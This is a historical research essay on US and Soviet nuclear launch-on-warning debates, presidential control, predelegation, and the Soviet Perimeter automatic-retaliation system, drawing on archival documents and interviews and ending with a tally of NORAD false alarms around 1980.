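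Paul Nitze, another member of the delegation, seemed to object more firmly. Launch on warning was "always contrary to US strategic policy", Nitze told a colleague that October, and would be "inexcusably dangerous" during a "time of intense crisis". But Nitze expected the Soviet Union to put several accurate warheads on each of its large missiles, which could then threaten the American silos. If that threat became even theoretically possible, Nitze thought, the United States might "be forced" to adopt launch on warning. The alternatives were to build a first-strike force or move the missiles to sea. The Archive's editors write that false alarms particularly worried Nitze, which may be true, but the phrases they quote are about the danger of a crisis, and Nitze's condition for accepting launch on warning was that the silos became vulnerable, not that sensors improved.

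Harold Brown, a physicist on the same delegation who later became defense secretary, was more favorable. He thought that if the United States could launch on "unambiguous" warning, a Soviet attack on the silos would be "relatively risky and unattractive." He conceded that this was not a "sure tactic" and distinguished having the capability from adopting it as doctrine. K. Wayne Smith, a program director at the National Security Council, replied that launch on warning might encourage either side to act too quickly in a crisis. Better American satellites could not fully remove that pressure, because it comes from how each side expects the other to behave.

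### The study that dismissed false alarms

In June 1971 the missile manufacturer McDonnell Douglas examined the whole procedure for the government's arms control agency. Its report, *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems*, dismisses the danger of a false alarm as "exaggerated". The company's analysts estimated that the northern radars would give a false alarm no more than once in seven years, and reported none since the system became fully operational. They expected the new satellites to have a very low rate too. Because the systems detected different physical effects, they called the chance of two correlated false alarms "infinitesimal". They concluded that under a launch-on-warning policy "no launch could ever occur as the result of a false alarm".

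That conclusion is much too strong. If the chance of an attack on a given day was one in a million, only about one radar alarm in 400 would be real, even with just one false alarm in seven years. The confidence therefore had to come from combining sensors, which the analysts assumed would fail independently. Their figures also looked better than Lynn's partly because Lynn counted the over-the-horizon radar's initial reports, while the contractor allowed up to five minutes of data processing to verify a detection. That processing would remove some errors but use up part of the warning time.

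The analysts were also confident because a serious Soviet attack would have to hit bomber bases and command centers in its first few minutes. Nuclear explosions on or over the United States would therefore confirm the sensors' warning before the Minuteman missiles could leave. They also argued that nobody could mistake a small accidental launch for a serious attack, since covering the escape routes from the silos even for an instant would take thirteen two-megaton warheads. Waiting for explosions would be a strong check if a president really did it, but it would also make the launch much less of a launch on *warning* and leave less time.

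Having dismissed sensor error, the analysts saw time as the main problem. Submarine missiles on flattened flight paths could reach the silos in 10 to 12 minutes. The analysts calculated that even if the president decided instantly, the first American missiles could not leave until about 19 minutes after an attack began. They allowed four minutes to prepare and send the order and eleven for the crews to decode it, check it and launch. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of quick launch, later told the Archive that the eleven-minute figure was out of date and that launching took three minutes at most.

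Even without the crews' delay, somebody had to reach the president, which the contractor's analysts called the most important and least predictable delay. In a surprise attack, they wrote, just assembling the national leaders and establishing who was in charge "could consume hours". The analysts looked at faster launch crews, earlier satellite warning, and agreements or naval forces to keep Soviet submarines at least 500 miles from the coast, rather than an automatic order. None of these measures would have taken the decision away from the president. A government that cared only about speed and accuracy had an obvious reason to consider an automatic order, because the sensors were supposedly almost free of error and the human decision was the slowest part.

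This silence is some evidence that people took presidential control for granted. But the arms control agency had asked whether launch on warning was technically feasible, not whether a machine should give the order.

### Keeping Moscow uncertain

Launch crews were already practicing launch on warning by the early 1970s. Blair recalled rehearsing it "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974, as the new satellites came into service. Officials continued to argue about whether launch on warning was a policy, an option, or only something for the Soviet Union to worry about.

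The National Security Council's *SALT (and Angola)* (1975), the minutes of a White House meeting on December 22, 1975, records senior officials discussing launch on warning in private. Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, warned that a launch-on-warning posture could be "accident-prone" and more dangerous. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, replied that the government could adjust its command systems to guard against launch on warning but should not say so publicly. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, said the ambiguity "must never be eliminated". Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no harm in appearing "irrational" to the Soviets, but William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said it could be a problem.

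Kissinger set one limit: "we would never launch without Presidential authority". The Archive's editors take this to suggest that launch on warning was already an available option. The remark is also the plainest statement of presidential control in these papers, and Kissinger made it in private, where he had no public to reassure. But he gave no reason for the limit, and he was speaking in front of President Ford, whose own power was under discussion. Nobody at the meeting disagreed. The State Department left the discussion of launch on warning out of the edited National Security Council minutes it published.

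The wish for ambiguity also affected tests. In the mid-1970s the Air Force proposed to fire a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite's warning, to prove the capability was real. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Ellsworth canceled the demonstration. The Archive's editors think he may have found it too controversial. A Pentagon official who supported the test had already warned that it might "revive emotional responses in Congress".

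### The option enters the war plan

The Carter administration reviewed the question in more detail. In June 1978 Murray, the Pentagon's head of program analysis, sent the defense secretary *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force* (Murray 1978), which analyzed launch under attack as one way of dealing with vulnerable silos. The report found that a credible capability to launch under attack could strengthen deterrence by creating "great uncertainty" among Soviet leaders, but rejected it as a substitute for a better-protected missile force.

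Its main objections were about the president. The analysts thought a president could decide in minutes but should not have to, "as a matter of policy". They added that if communications with the president failed, authority would have to pass very quickly to "a properly briefed and survivable figure", and every possible successor would need to understand the warning systems. But according to another Carter-era review, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, only the president, the vice president and the defense secretary received briefings on the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

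Perfect sensors would help a little here by reducing the time a president spent wondering whether the attack was real, but they would not help with choosing a response or with finding someone authorized to choose if the president was dead.

Slocombe's *Launch on Warning*, an October 1978 memo for the leaders of the Pentagon, contains the broadest objection. Slocombe called adopting the strategy dangerous, wrong and ineffective, and suggested that distrust would remain even if someone proved the system technically "foolproof". Slocombe considered relying on launch on warning unacceptable militarily, technically and politically, and also "morally".

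This is the best evidence in the American papers of an objection that better sensors would not remove. The memo has to be read with care, though, because government censors deleted large parts of it, and the surviving text does not show whose distrust Slocombe meant. If Slocombe expected the public to distrust even a foolproof system, that was a judgment about politics. The moral objection was Slocombe's own, but it was to *relying* on firing early, and Slocombe could have held it whether a president or a computer gave the order.

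Harold Brown, now defense secretary, accepted a limited option anyway. A targeting review for the administration repeated the worries about accidental war and about forcing a president to "use or lose" the missiles, but it recommended an option that would use only land-based missiles. Brown's department described this as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and said it could not replace efforts to make the missiles less vulnerable. The option entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the national nuclear war plan, on October 1, 1979. During the 1980s planners expanded it to include bombers and submarine missiles.

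Better sensors clearly helped bring this about. In 1960 the Planning Board had doubted that any warning system would justify launching missiles before bombs had exploded. Brown had made "unambiguous" warning a condition in 1970, and the satellites then came into service. The Joint Chiefs' new definition of launch under attack required warning of an attack but not a confirmed explosion. The order to launch still had to come from the "National Command Authorities", meaning the president and defense secretary or their successors.

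### Odom's early-morning call

At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, when the new option was two days old, the Pentagon's command center telephoned William Odom of the White House national security staff. Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine missile heading for a point 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer to open an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered opening one but decided against it. The alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

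Five days later Odom (1979), in *Launch From Under Attack*, urged Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to have the option withdrawn. Odom argued that the warning system was not good enough, and found it "more troubling" that the Soviets would probably attack and disable it. The option also targeted silos that would already be empty, and he could not see what it would achieve "beyond provoking a major Soviet response". He warned that if the president then ordered a larger attack, explosions from the earlier strike would destroy many of the incoming American warheads. And if news of the option leaked, it would look like an admission of strategic inferiority.

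Odom's memo shows that doubts about sensors persisted even after the satellites had been in service for years. Odom was a well-placed official, and he put sensor error at the top of his list of objections. A month later, on November 9, NORAD had a much larger false alarm. Sensors had improved enough to persuade Brown, but not Odom. Several of Odom's other objections concerned whether the plan made military sense, and would have applied even if the warning were certain.

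The same disagreement reached the public. In the journal *International Security*, Richard Garwin, a physicist and government science adviser, treated launch under attack as a possible remedy for the vulnerability of Minuteman missiles and a way to strengthen deterrence. Iklé, who had warned about accidents in the 1975 meeting, attacked the idea in the *Washington Post* in June 1980 under the headline "The Growing Risk of War by Accident". The two arguments do not directly contradict each other, because a posture may discourage a deliberate attack while making an accidental war more likely. Choosing between the arguments requires some estimate of how likely each of those events is.

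The option may not have worked. In mid-1981 a Pentagon review found that in one scenario commanders would have only 3.5 minutes between the appearance of the first submarine missile and attacks on the command system. No combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The review rated the chance of reliably carrying out the launch as "extremely low". The Reagan administration responded by pushing for better communications and command systems.

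Reagan's directive on nuclear planning that year, NSDD 13, was a compromise. The United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners unsure how it might respond and be ready to launch its "recallable" bombers on warning. The Planning Board had drawn the same distinction between bombers and missiles in 1960. After sensors had improved for two decades, the government was more willing to have a quick-launch option for missiles, but it still did not want to depend on one.

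### Which objections faded

The table sorts the objections by their stated grounds, leaving out motives that only the Archive's editors suggested.

| Year | Who objected | Grounds | Would better sensors answer them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | National Security Council Planning Board | Sensor error; haste | The errors, yes; the haste, only partly |
| About 1962 | McNamara, as a witness recalled | None given; preferred more missiles | Apparently not |
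| 1969 | Nixon White House | Sensor error | Yes |
| 1970 | Gerard Smith | Sensor error; stability | Partly |
| 1970 | Nitze | Stability in a crisis | Only partly |
| 1975 | Iklé | Accidents | Partly |
| 1978 | Murray | Haste; transfer of presidential authority | Very little |
| 1978 | Slocombe | Distrust; military, technical, political and moral grounds | The technical grounds, perhaps |
| 1979 | Odom | Sensor error; attacks on sensors; poor targeting; public reaction | Only the errors |

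Sensor error is a prominent concern in the papers up to 1970. By 1978 the Pentagon's analysts were more concerned about haste, and they may well have been reacting to better sensors. A president's ten-minute limit for acting on a warning matters little until the warning is believable. Kissinger's condition about presidential authority is not in the table because it was not an objection to firing early; a president could meet it and still launch on warning.

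The reliability explanation therefore accounts fairly well for when the United States was prepared to fire. But during the same years, Soviet missiles became a greater threat to the silos, which increased the apparent gain from firing early, and officials came to value Soviet uncertainty for its own sake. Nitze's reasoning shows that vulnerability alone could push an opponent of the policy toward it. No document isolates the effect of the satellites, so it would be wrong to attribute the 1979 option to them alone.

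The papers contain much less about why the president kept the decision. In the debate over quick launch, officials disagreed about whether the president should decide faster or have more time. They were not choosing between a president and a computer. Many military records remain secret, so an unreleased file could contain a proposal for automatic launch. But unreliable missile warning cannot explain how presidential control began, because Truman's order of August 1945 came fifteen years before the United States had any system to warn of missiles. Kos and Gibbons (2025) connect that order to plans for a third atomic bomb on August 19.

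### Permission given in advance

The Planning Board considered something close to an automatic rule. In 1960 it worried that the first missiles might destroy Washington and leave nobody to order retaliation. One answer was an "a priori response doctrine", decided before the war, under which subordinate commanders could launch the surviving missiles once more than a set number of American bases had been hit. The bomb alarm could supply the count.

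Such a rule would have needed very little from the commanders, because the condition was a number, a machine could report when the attack had passed it, and the evidence would be actual explosions. The Board nevertheless wrote of commanders launching the missiles, and warned against relying only on such a rule. It argued for flexibility because a nuclear war could begin in too many ways to foresee them all. The Soviets might also hold back part of their force to blackmail the survivors, and the United States might then want to change its response or keep some weapons in reserve as a threat. The Board did not claim that only a president was entitled to decide, and it still asked for a doctrine that could work if the seat of government was destroyed.

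Presidents from Eisenhower onward gave some commanders advance authority to order nuclear retaliation. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, writes that commanders could use it in circumstances such as losing contact with national leaders while detecting signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Versions of this predelegation existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed in 1993 that they were still in force. Blair also writes that, contrary to widespread belief, the military held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. No physical lock enforced a president's control over launch, so it depended on officers following the rules.

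Predelegation rules out the simplest version of the principle explanation, in which the president must always make the final decision personally. It also weakens the version based on political command, because Truman had wanted to keep the bomb away from overeager officers, but later presidents allowed certain officers to use it. The legal version survives more easily, because the officers would be acting on authority that a president had given them. Even Kissinger's 1975 promise that nobody would launch without presidential *authority* fits this version, since a president could have granted that authority years before.

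Predelegation is also weak evidence against the idea that leaders simply guard their power. Its conditions let a general act only when the president was dead or out of reach, so presidents gave up power only in cases where they could not have used it.

The commanders also needed stronger evidence than the president did. According to Blair's account to the Archive, their instructions required them to wait for confirmation of an attack, though not for massive destruction, while a president could choose to fire on sensor reports alone. The government seems to have demanded better evidence as the decision moved further from the president, which raises the question of whether near-certain evidence would have been enough for it to accept a launch that no person decided on.

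Clear evidence of an attack was apparently not enough to take the decision away from people. Under predelegation, the United States left it to an officer even after explosions on American soil, which are about as clear as such evidence can be. This is the hardest American fact to reconcile with the reliability explanation, at least if sensor error is supposed to be the only reason for keeping people in charge. Yet it does not prove that officials believed a person had to decide. They already had officers in protected or airborne command posts, including one that the Air Force kept in flight at all times, so they had little need to build a machine for the job. The Planning Board's recorded reason for not relying on a fixed rule was that war would bring situations the rule had not anticipated. That objection concerns performance, and it would be much weaker against a machine that could handle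 such situations better than an officer.

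## What Soviet documents and interviews say about automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union planned to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, so it did not have to treat a radar track as final proof of an attack. Its engineers also designed a machine that would have ordered the retaliation by itself. Soviet officials therefore had to choose whether an officer or a computer would act on nearly certain evidence, a choice that does not appear in the American papers.

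Few Soviet documents about whether to automate retaliation are public, and most of the evidence comes from people who talked about it after the Cold War. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) collects much of their testimony. Hines, who had analyzed Soviet strategy for the US government, interviewed generals, missile designers and party officials between 1990 and 1994. They disagreed about some basic facts, including whether an automatic retaliation system existed.

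### From alarm to launch order

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet procedure, partly from a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet specialist in nuclear command. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Getting from an alarm to a launch took five steps:

1. Satellites or radars raised an alarm, and the warning system classed it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers probably checked most alarms before passing them on, though the system may have forwarded a "massive launch" automatically.
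2. The duty officer at the General Staff, the military high command, called the leaders into a conference. It probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If the leaders agreed, they sent a *preliminary command* from their portable terminals. This connected the channels that a launch order would need, but it launched nothing.
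4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, which would normally be nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
5. The leaders decided whether to order a launch.

A mistaken preliminary command would have done far less harm than a mistaken launch, so the leaders could reasonably have sent one in response to a doubtful alarm. It was still risky, because it could also authorize a reserve command post to order a launch if the leaders died.

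Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. Sensors could confirm a nuclear explosion, but a person still had to judge whether it was an attack.

Technical controls also limited leaders' ability to order a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, explains that the supreme commander could not send a launch order until the early-warning system had issued a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the supreme commander and the defense minister would have had to tell officers to create that signal by hand. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes a similar restraint in Russia's current system. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General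 Staff each have a terminal, and permission to launch requires codes from at least two of them.

These shared vetoes are some evidence against the idea that leaders were only guarding their power, though senior Soviet officials may not have trusted one another with sole control.

### Why the Soviet Union planned to wait

In the late 1960s, Soviet missile designers argued so fiercely about strategy that the dispute became known as the "small civil war". A government commission considered launch on warning and recommended riding out an attack instead.

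Podvig thinks this made sense because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union also had no forward radars like the American one in Greenland, so its radars would have detected incoming warheads late. Satellites could confirm an attack independently, but in Podvig's view they could not give the leaders more time to decide. The Soviet Union also did not need many of its missiles to survive an attack. By one military estimate, even if only about 15% of mobile launchers survived, they could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

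Unreliable warning also mattered. General Andriian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on strategy, told Hines that officers had considered launching as soon as their sensors detected an attack. They found this "problematic" because things like flocks of geese caused false warnings, so they created a procedure that brought several people into the decision. This is some of the most direct evidence from any country for the reliability explanation, because a senior planner named false alarms as the reason for involving more people.

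Danilevich added that launch on warning became a real option around 1980, once the Soviet Union had satellites, better radars and automated control systems. So better sensors made the military more willing to fire early, as in the United States.

It is hard to establish how willing Soviet leaders were to launch before impact. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines that they were preparing only for such a launch. Satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before the first warhead landed, and radars would confirm it with about 14 minutes left. An order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, so Korobushin thought the leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide. The 2001 chapter also lists launch on warning among the main Soviet options. Podvig now describes it as technically possible but extremely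 risky, which leaves open whether the leaders would have ordered it. Officers who spent their careers making a fast launch possible may have exaggerated how ready the politicians were to order one, although Korobushin knew the equipment first-hand.

Iurii Mozzhorin, who ran the leading missile research institute, had objected to the idea in 1966. At a meeting about whether to strengthen the missile silos, some officers argued that this was unnecessary because they would launch before the enemy's missiles arrived. Mozzhorin asked whether ten minutes and one duty officer's report from a radar post were enough for anyone to "push the button that may take millions of lives", and by his own account nobody answered.

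Mozzhorin's objection may have been moral, but he was also arguing for stronger silos, which would have made the rushed decision unnecessary. According to a colleague, he later approved a design for automatic retaliation. If so, he objected to haste and thin evidence rather than to letting a machine give the order.

### Perimeter

Waiting for explosions before retaliating was risky because the first ones might kill the leaders or cut their lines to the missiles. A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester who compared the two superpowers' command systems, called communications the Soviet "Achilles' heel". He calculated that after an all-out attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles. Two research institutes put the figure at 6% and 10%.

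The Soviet military built a backup communication system called Perimeter. It used *command rockets*, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to the 2001 chapter, the rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and its codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

Somebody still had to launch the command rockets, and a reserve command post could do so if the leaders were dead. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, three conditions had to hold:

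- the leaders had given permission beforehand, probably along with the preliminary command;
- the equipment confirmed that the post had lost contact with the supreme commander;
- sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

This resembles American predelegation, except that equipment checked two of the conditions.

Blair described a test of the system on November 13, 1984. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, and it allowed the station to act alone. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile, which launched toward the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual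 in the test.

Ryabikhin notes that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011, twenty years after the Soviet Union collapsed, that Perimeter was still on duty. Ryabikhin also repeats an unconfirmed report that its central software uses artificial intelligence, but warns that most of what people know about the system comes from rumor.

### How automatic was it?

Many writers call Perimeter the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that would retaliate even if nobody were left alive to order it. Four of Hines's interviewees discussed an automatic trigger for the command rockets.

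| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalii Kataev | Adviser on strategic arms in the party's Central Committee | Leaders could "unblock" triggers that would fire the command rockets on sensing light, shock, radiation or pressure from a nuclear strike |
| Varfolomei Korobushin | General responsible for the missile forces' control systems | The automatic system was in place in 1992, but switched off except in a crisis |
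| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of Mozzhorin's institute | Helped design the trigger, which Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected on Korobushin's advice |
| Andriian Danilevich | General Staff adviser on strategy | Both superpowers had such ideas, and the Soviet side rejected them |

Korobushin's and Surikov's accounts are the hardest to reconcile, because Surikov said Korobushin had the trigger stopped. Korobushin may have been thinking of Perimeter as the military actually built it. He also had a reason to exaggerate. Hines had just asked about an American directive that suggested attacking the Soviet leadership early in a war, and Korobushin answered that such an attack would have been "futile" because the missiles would launch anyway. Hines recalls that he said this rather suddenly "and with anger".

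Some of the confusion arises because "automatic" can describe how an order travels, how a missile fires, or how the decision is made. Perimeter certainly sent orders and fired missiles automatically. Danilevich told Hines that a rocket would signal "the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons" after an attack, and said a few minutes later that the Soviet Union had rejected automatic retaliation. These statements are compatible if a person launched the rocket.

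In Blair's account, a small team at the radio station would carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else was automatic. Podvig concedes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators had, but concludes that the system never ran in a fully automatic mode and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. The dispute is over whether the few people in the bunker would have made a decision or only worked the equipment. If they only worked the equipment, nobody would have decided whether to launch after the leaders died.

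The 1984 test does not settle this. It showed that an order could travel from the General Staff to a missile without help from local crews, but the crew at the radio station was taking part in an exercise and had nothing to decide. The two sides are also less independent than they look. The 2001 chapter, which concludes that the military never deployed the automatic version, relies on Blair's other work and on Yarynich for much of its information about the command system.

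### A complaint from 1985

The best evidence is an internal paper on making the strategic forces more effective. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's department for military industry, prepared it in 1985. He complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The top command would switch the system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". He considered the idea "extremely important from the military and political point of view".

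Belyakov would hardly have complained about neglect if the Soviet Union already had such a system. Kataev, who told Hines that the automatic trigger was part of the existing system, had apparently been an adviser in the same department. Belyakov, a senior official writing at the time, is a better witness on this point than Kataev, who was recalling it eight years later, though Soviet military secrecy was so strict that even Belyakov may not have known everything.

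The paper also fits Surikov's account. He said that Mozzhorin and a senior official for military industry had approved the trigger before Akhromeev turned it down. Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and Hines infers that he rejected the trigger after that. If so, the head of the industry department was complaining soon after the military had refused a trigger that industry wanted.

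The notification was meant for deterrence, because the machine's ability to retaliate after the leaders' deaths would discourage an enemy from killing them only if the enemy knew about it. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents of the period that the idea lacked enough support among the leadership. The documents do not show who opposed it or whether the general secretary ever considered it.

### The reasons people gave

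Danilevich gave the clearest reason for refusing automatic retaliation. He called it "a dangerous business because automation is automation" and said it could cause an accidental nuclear war. Hines suggested that the leaders could switch the machine on only when they needed it. Danilevich answered that it was now better to keep a reserve of mobile and submarine missiles that an enemy could hardly destroy, along with several command centers able to order their use. He said a tenth of the original force would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage.

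That answer contains two separate objections, that the machine might start a war by mistake and that the Soviet Union didn't need it.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a more specific version of the first objection. In the original plan for Perimeter, the supreme commander could activate the system at the first signs of an attack. The command rockets would then launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. This was supposed to guarantee retaliation if the leaders died, while letting them cancel it if the alarm was false. The planners dropped this plan partly because they feared they might be unable to stop the process once it began.

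The countdown's logic resembles Winnefeld's proposal for a delayed strike that a president can cancel, and it has the same weak point. As the chapter describes it, the countdown did not require an explosion, so ordinary distrust of missile warning could explain its rejection. The sensor-driven trigger that Surikov worked on is a much better test of principle, because it would have waited for a nuclear strike.

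Surikov did not tell Hines why Akhromeev rejected that trigger. The only objections on record are practical. None of the four witnesses said that a machine has no right to order a nuclear strike, or that a person must answer for such an order. They may have held such beliefs without mentioning them, especially since Hines was mainly asking about strategy.

Two accounts suggest that Soviet leaders dreaded the launch decision. Igor Illarionov, a general who worked for Defense Minister Dmitrii Ustinov, recalled that neither Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted personal responsibility for a launch before impact. According to Danilevich, officers gave Brezhnev a real button to press at an exercise in 1972, and he turned pale, began to sweat and repeatedly asked the defense minister whether it was definitely an exercise. Leaders who felt this way probably had some reason other than enjoyment of power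 for keeping the decision. But dread could lead someone either to reject automatic retaliation or to want it. Danilevich also said that the political leaders took no part in nuclear exercises between 1972 and 1990, so the refusal of automatic retaliation may have come mostly from generals.

### Does better evidence lead to automation?

The Soviet Union designed a trigger that would have automatically ordered retaliation after nuclear explosions, but apparently decided against using it. If governments kept people in charge only because warning sensors made mistakes, the Soviet Union should have automated this order, so sensor error cannot be the whole explanation.

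But the reliability explanation covers computers as well as sensors, since a computer can fail even when its sensors work perfectly. Danilevich's fear of an accidental war fits this explanation well. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test program could have shown that a complicated automatic system met that standard.

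Switching the machine on only in a crisis would have reduced this danger without removing it. If it was on for ten days in ten years, a random fault would have had 1/365 as much time to cause a launch as if it were always on. But it would have been running when communications were most likely to fail for reasons other than an attack, and when the other side was most likely to misread a rocket launch.

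The second objection, that the machine was unnecessary, is also strong. A machine's speed matters much less once warheads have landed. Its main advantage over a crew in a protected bunker is that it would act if the crew were dead, unable to work the equipment or unwilling to give the order. If, for example, the crew would successfully order retaliation in 95% of real attacks, a perfect machine could raise that figure by at most five percentage points, and it would create some new risk of starting a war by accident. A government could reasonably reject the machine on those grounds without holding any view about who is entitled to decide.

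A vulnerable command system should make automation more attractive, and the Soviet system was so vulnerable that Kalashnikov expected almost none of its missiles to launch. The military responded with command rockets, bunkers and reserve posts, which made an order more likely to get through but still required a person to give it. This is modest evidence that officials preferred to leave the decision to a person, though fear of malfunction would have led them to the same design.

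The Soviet Union did automate parts of its satellite warning system. Ryabikhin writes that the system was originally meant to include a visual channel, so that an operator could help judge whether missiles were coming. The designers later dropped it, arguing that highly qualified experts had written and tested the software, while an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion. The system also raised the threat level automatically, although an operator could send a separate message to argue that the warning was wrong.

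Soviet engineers trusted software to interpret faint signals from space, the source of false alarms, while the military kept people in charge of retaliation after actual explosions, when the evidence was best. Officials would have done nearly the opposite if they had simply put people wherever the sensors were worst. Their choice makes sense if they cared about the consequences of each mistake, since other people could still catch a false warning but nobody could recall a missile. It also makes sense if they thought a person should give the final order. We can't tell from the design alone which of these motives they had.

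The principle of political command explains the refusal to automate retaliation less well, because a reserve post passed the decision to officers the leaders might never have met. Leaders who worried about disobedient generals therefore had some reason to prefer an automatic system.

The generals had the opposite interest, because the machine would have taken over one of their jobs, and according to Surikov, two of them were responsible for rejecting it. That interest may have influenced Akhromeev, though no document or witness shows that it did. The military won, although several of Hines's witnesses complained that the Soviet arms industry usually got its way, even when that meant building missiles the forces didn't need. The objections to automatic retaliation may have been unusually strong, or industry may have given up the project easily because a few sensors and triggers would have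 kept far fewer factories busy than a new missile.

All of these readings are uncertain because the available records are incomplete. No public document gives Akhromeev's reasons, and the instructions for operators at the reserve post remain secret. If those instructions required the crew to launch whenever the three conditions were met, the crew may have had very little room for judgment, and the Soviet Union came closer to automatic retaliation than Podvig believes.

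### "Reliable data" in Russian doctrine

Unlike the old Soviet plan to wait for explosions, Russia's published doctrine now allows nuclear use on warning of an attack. Podvig quotes the 2020 version, in which Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. The 2024 version also allows nuclear use on reliable data of a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which seems to include aircraft as well as missiles.

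These clauses openly allow Russia to launch on warning, based only on sensor data, but do not commit it to doing so. Podvig suggests the government may have wanted to make an attacker less certain of Russia's response. He thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same because the old reasons for waiting still apply.

The wording also doesn't specify how reliable the data must be. Under the procedure described in the 2001 chapter, a "missile attack" signal normally required satellites to detect a launch and radars to confirm it. Radars alone could also produce the signal, but their data probably had to meet stricter criteria. "Reliable data" may refer to a similar standard, or it may leave the judgment to whoever is in charge.

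In either case, the phrase is about what evidence would justify a launch and how early Russia might fire. A leader can decline to exercise a right to use nuclear weapons, and nothing in the quoted clauses makes the response automatic. A Russian president could trust the warning system's data completely and still choose to wait.

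## What the record of false alarms shows

The reliability explanation owes much of its appeal to a few famous false alarms. There is good evidence that people caught the machines' mistakes, but much less evidence that governments left launch decisions to people for that reason.

### Counting false alarms

When a sensor picks up something that might be a missile, duty officers at the American command centers hold a *missile display conference*, a call to work out what it is. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a *threat assessment conference* brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and starts measures to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* adds the president. Nobody had ever convened one by 1980, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators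 who investigated that year's alarms.

| Type of conference | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 3,815 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat | 78 | 149 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 (to October) |

Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, estimates that there were about 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year in these two years, fewer than 100 of them about possible threats. That is right for 1979, but Hart and Goldwater's figures for 1980 (2,159 routine conferences and 69 possible threats) run only through the end of June. The full-year figures in the table come from NORAD data that Marsh reprinted. In 1980 duty officers evaluated about three possible attacks a week, all of them false alarms.

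By 1983 the number of possible threats had reached 255. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to hold a conference, so the increase is not evidence that the equipment was getting worse.

A much larger figure also circulates, of 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, takes it from a 1986 publication of the Center for Defense Information, which added that more than 5% were serious enough to need a second look. The figure is almost certainly a count of routine conferences. Those in Marsh's data add up to 17,796 for 1977 through 1983, which would leave 2,988 for 1984, close to the numbers for the years just before. Officers held these conferences because a satellite had detected something hot or somebody had repositioned a sensor, so the figure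 does not show that the system reported an attack on the United States 20,784 times.

The routine count also leaves out an important kind of failure, in which computers or communication links sent false information when no sensor had detected anything. NORAD kept no records of these failures before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year.

Hart and Goldwater list the causes of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile, and this alarm woke Odom. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles for training, and the path of one looked unusual. Computers and communication equipment caused the two that became famous, on November 9, 1979, and June 3, 1980.

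### June 3, 1980

The fault behind the June alarm first appeared on May 28. For six seconds a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles, while one at the Pentagon's alternate command center in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

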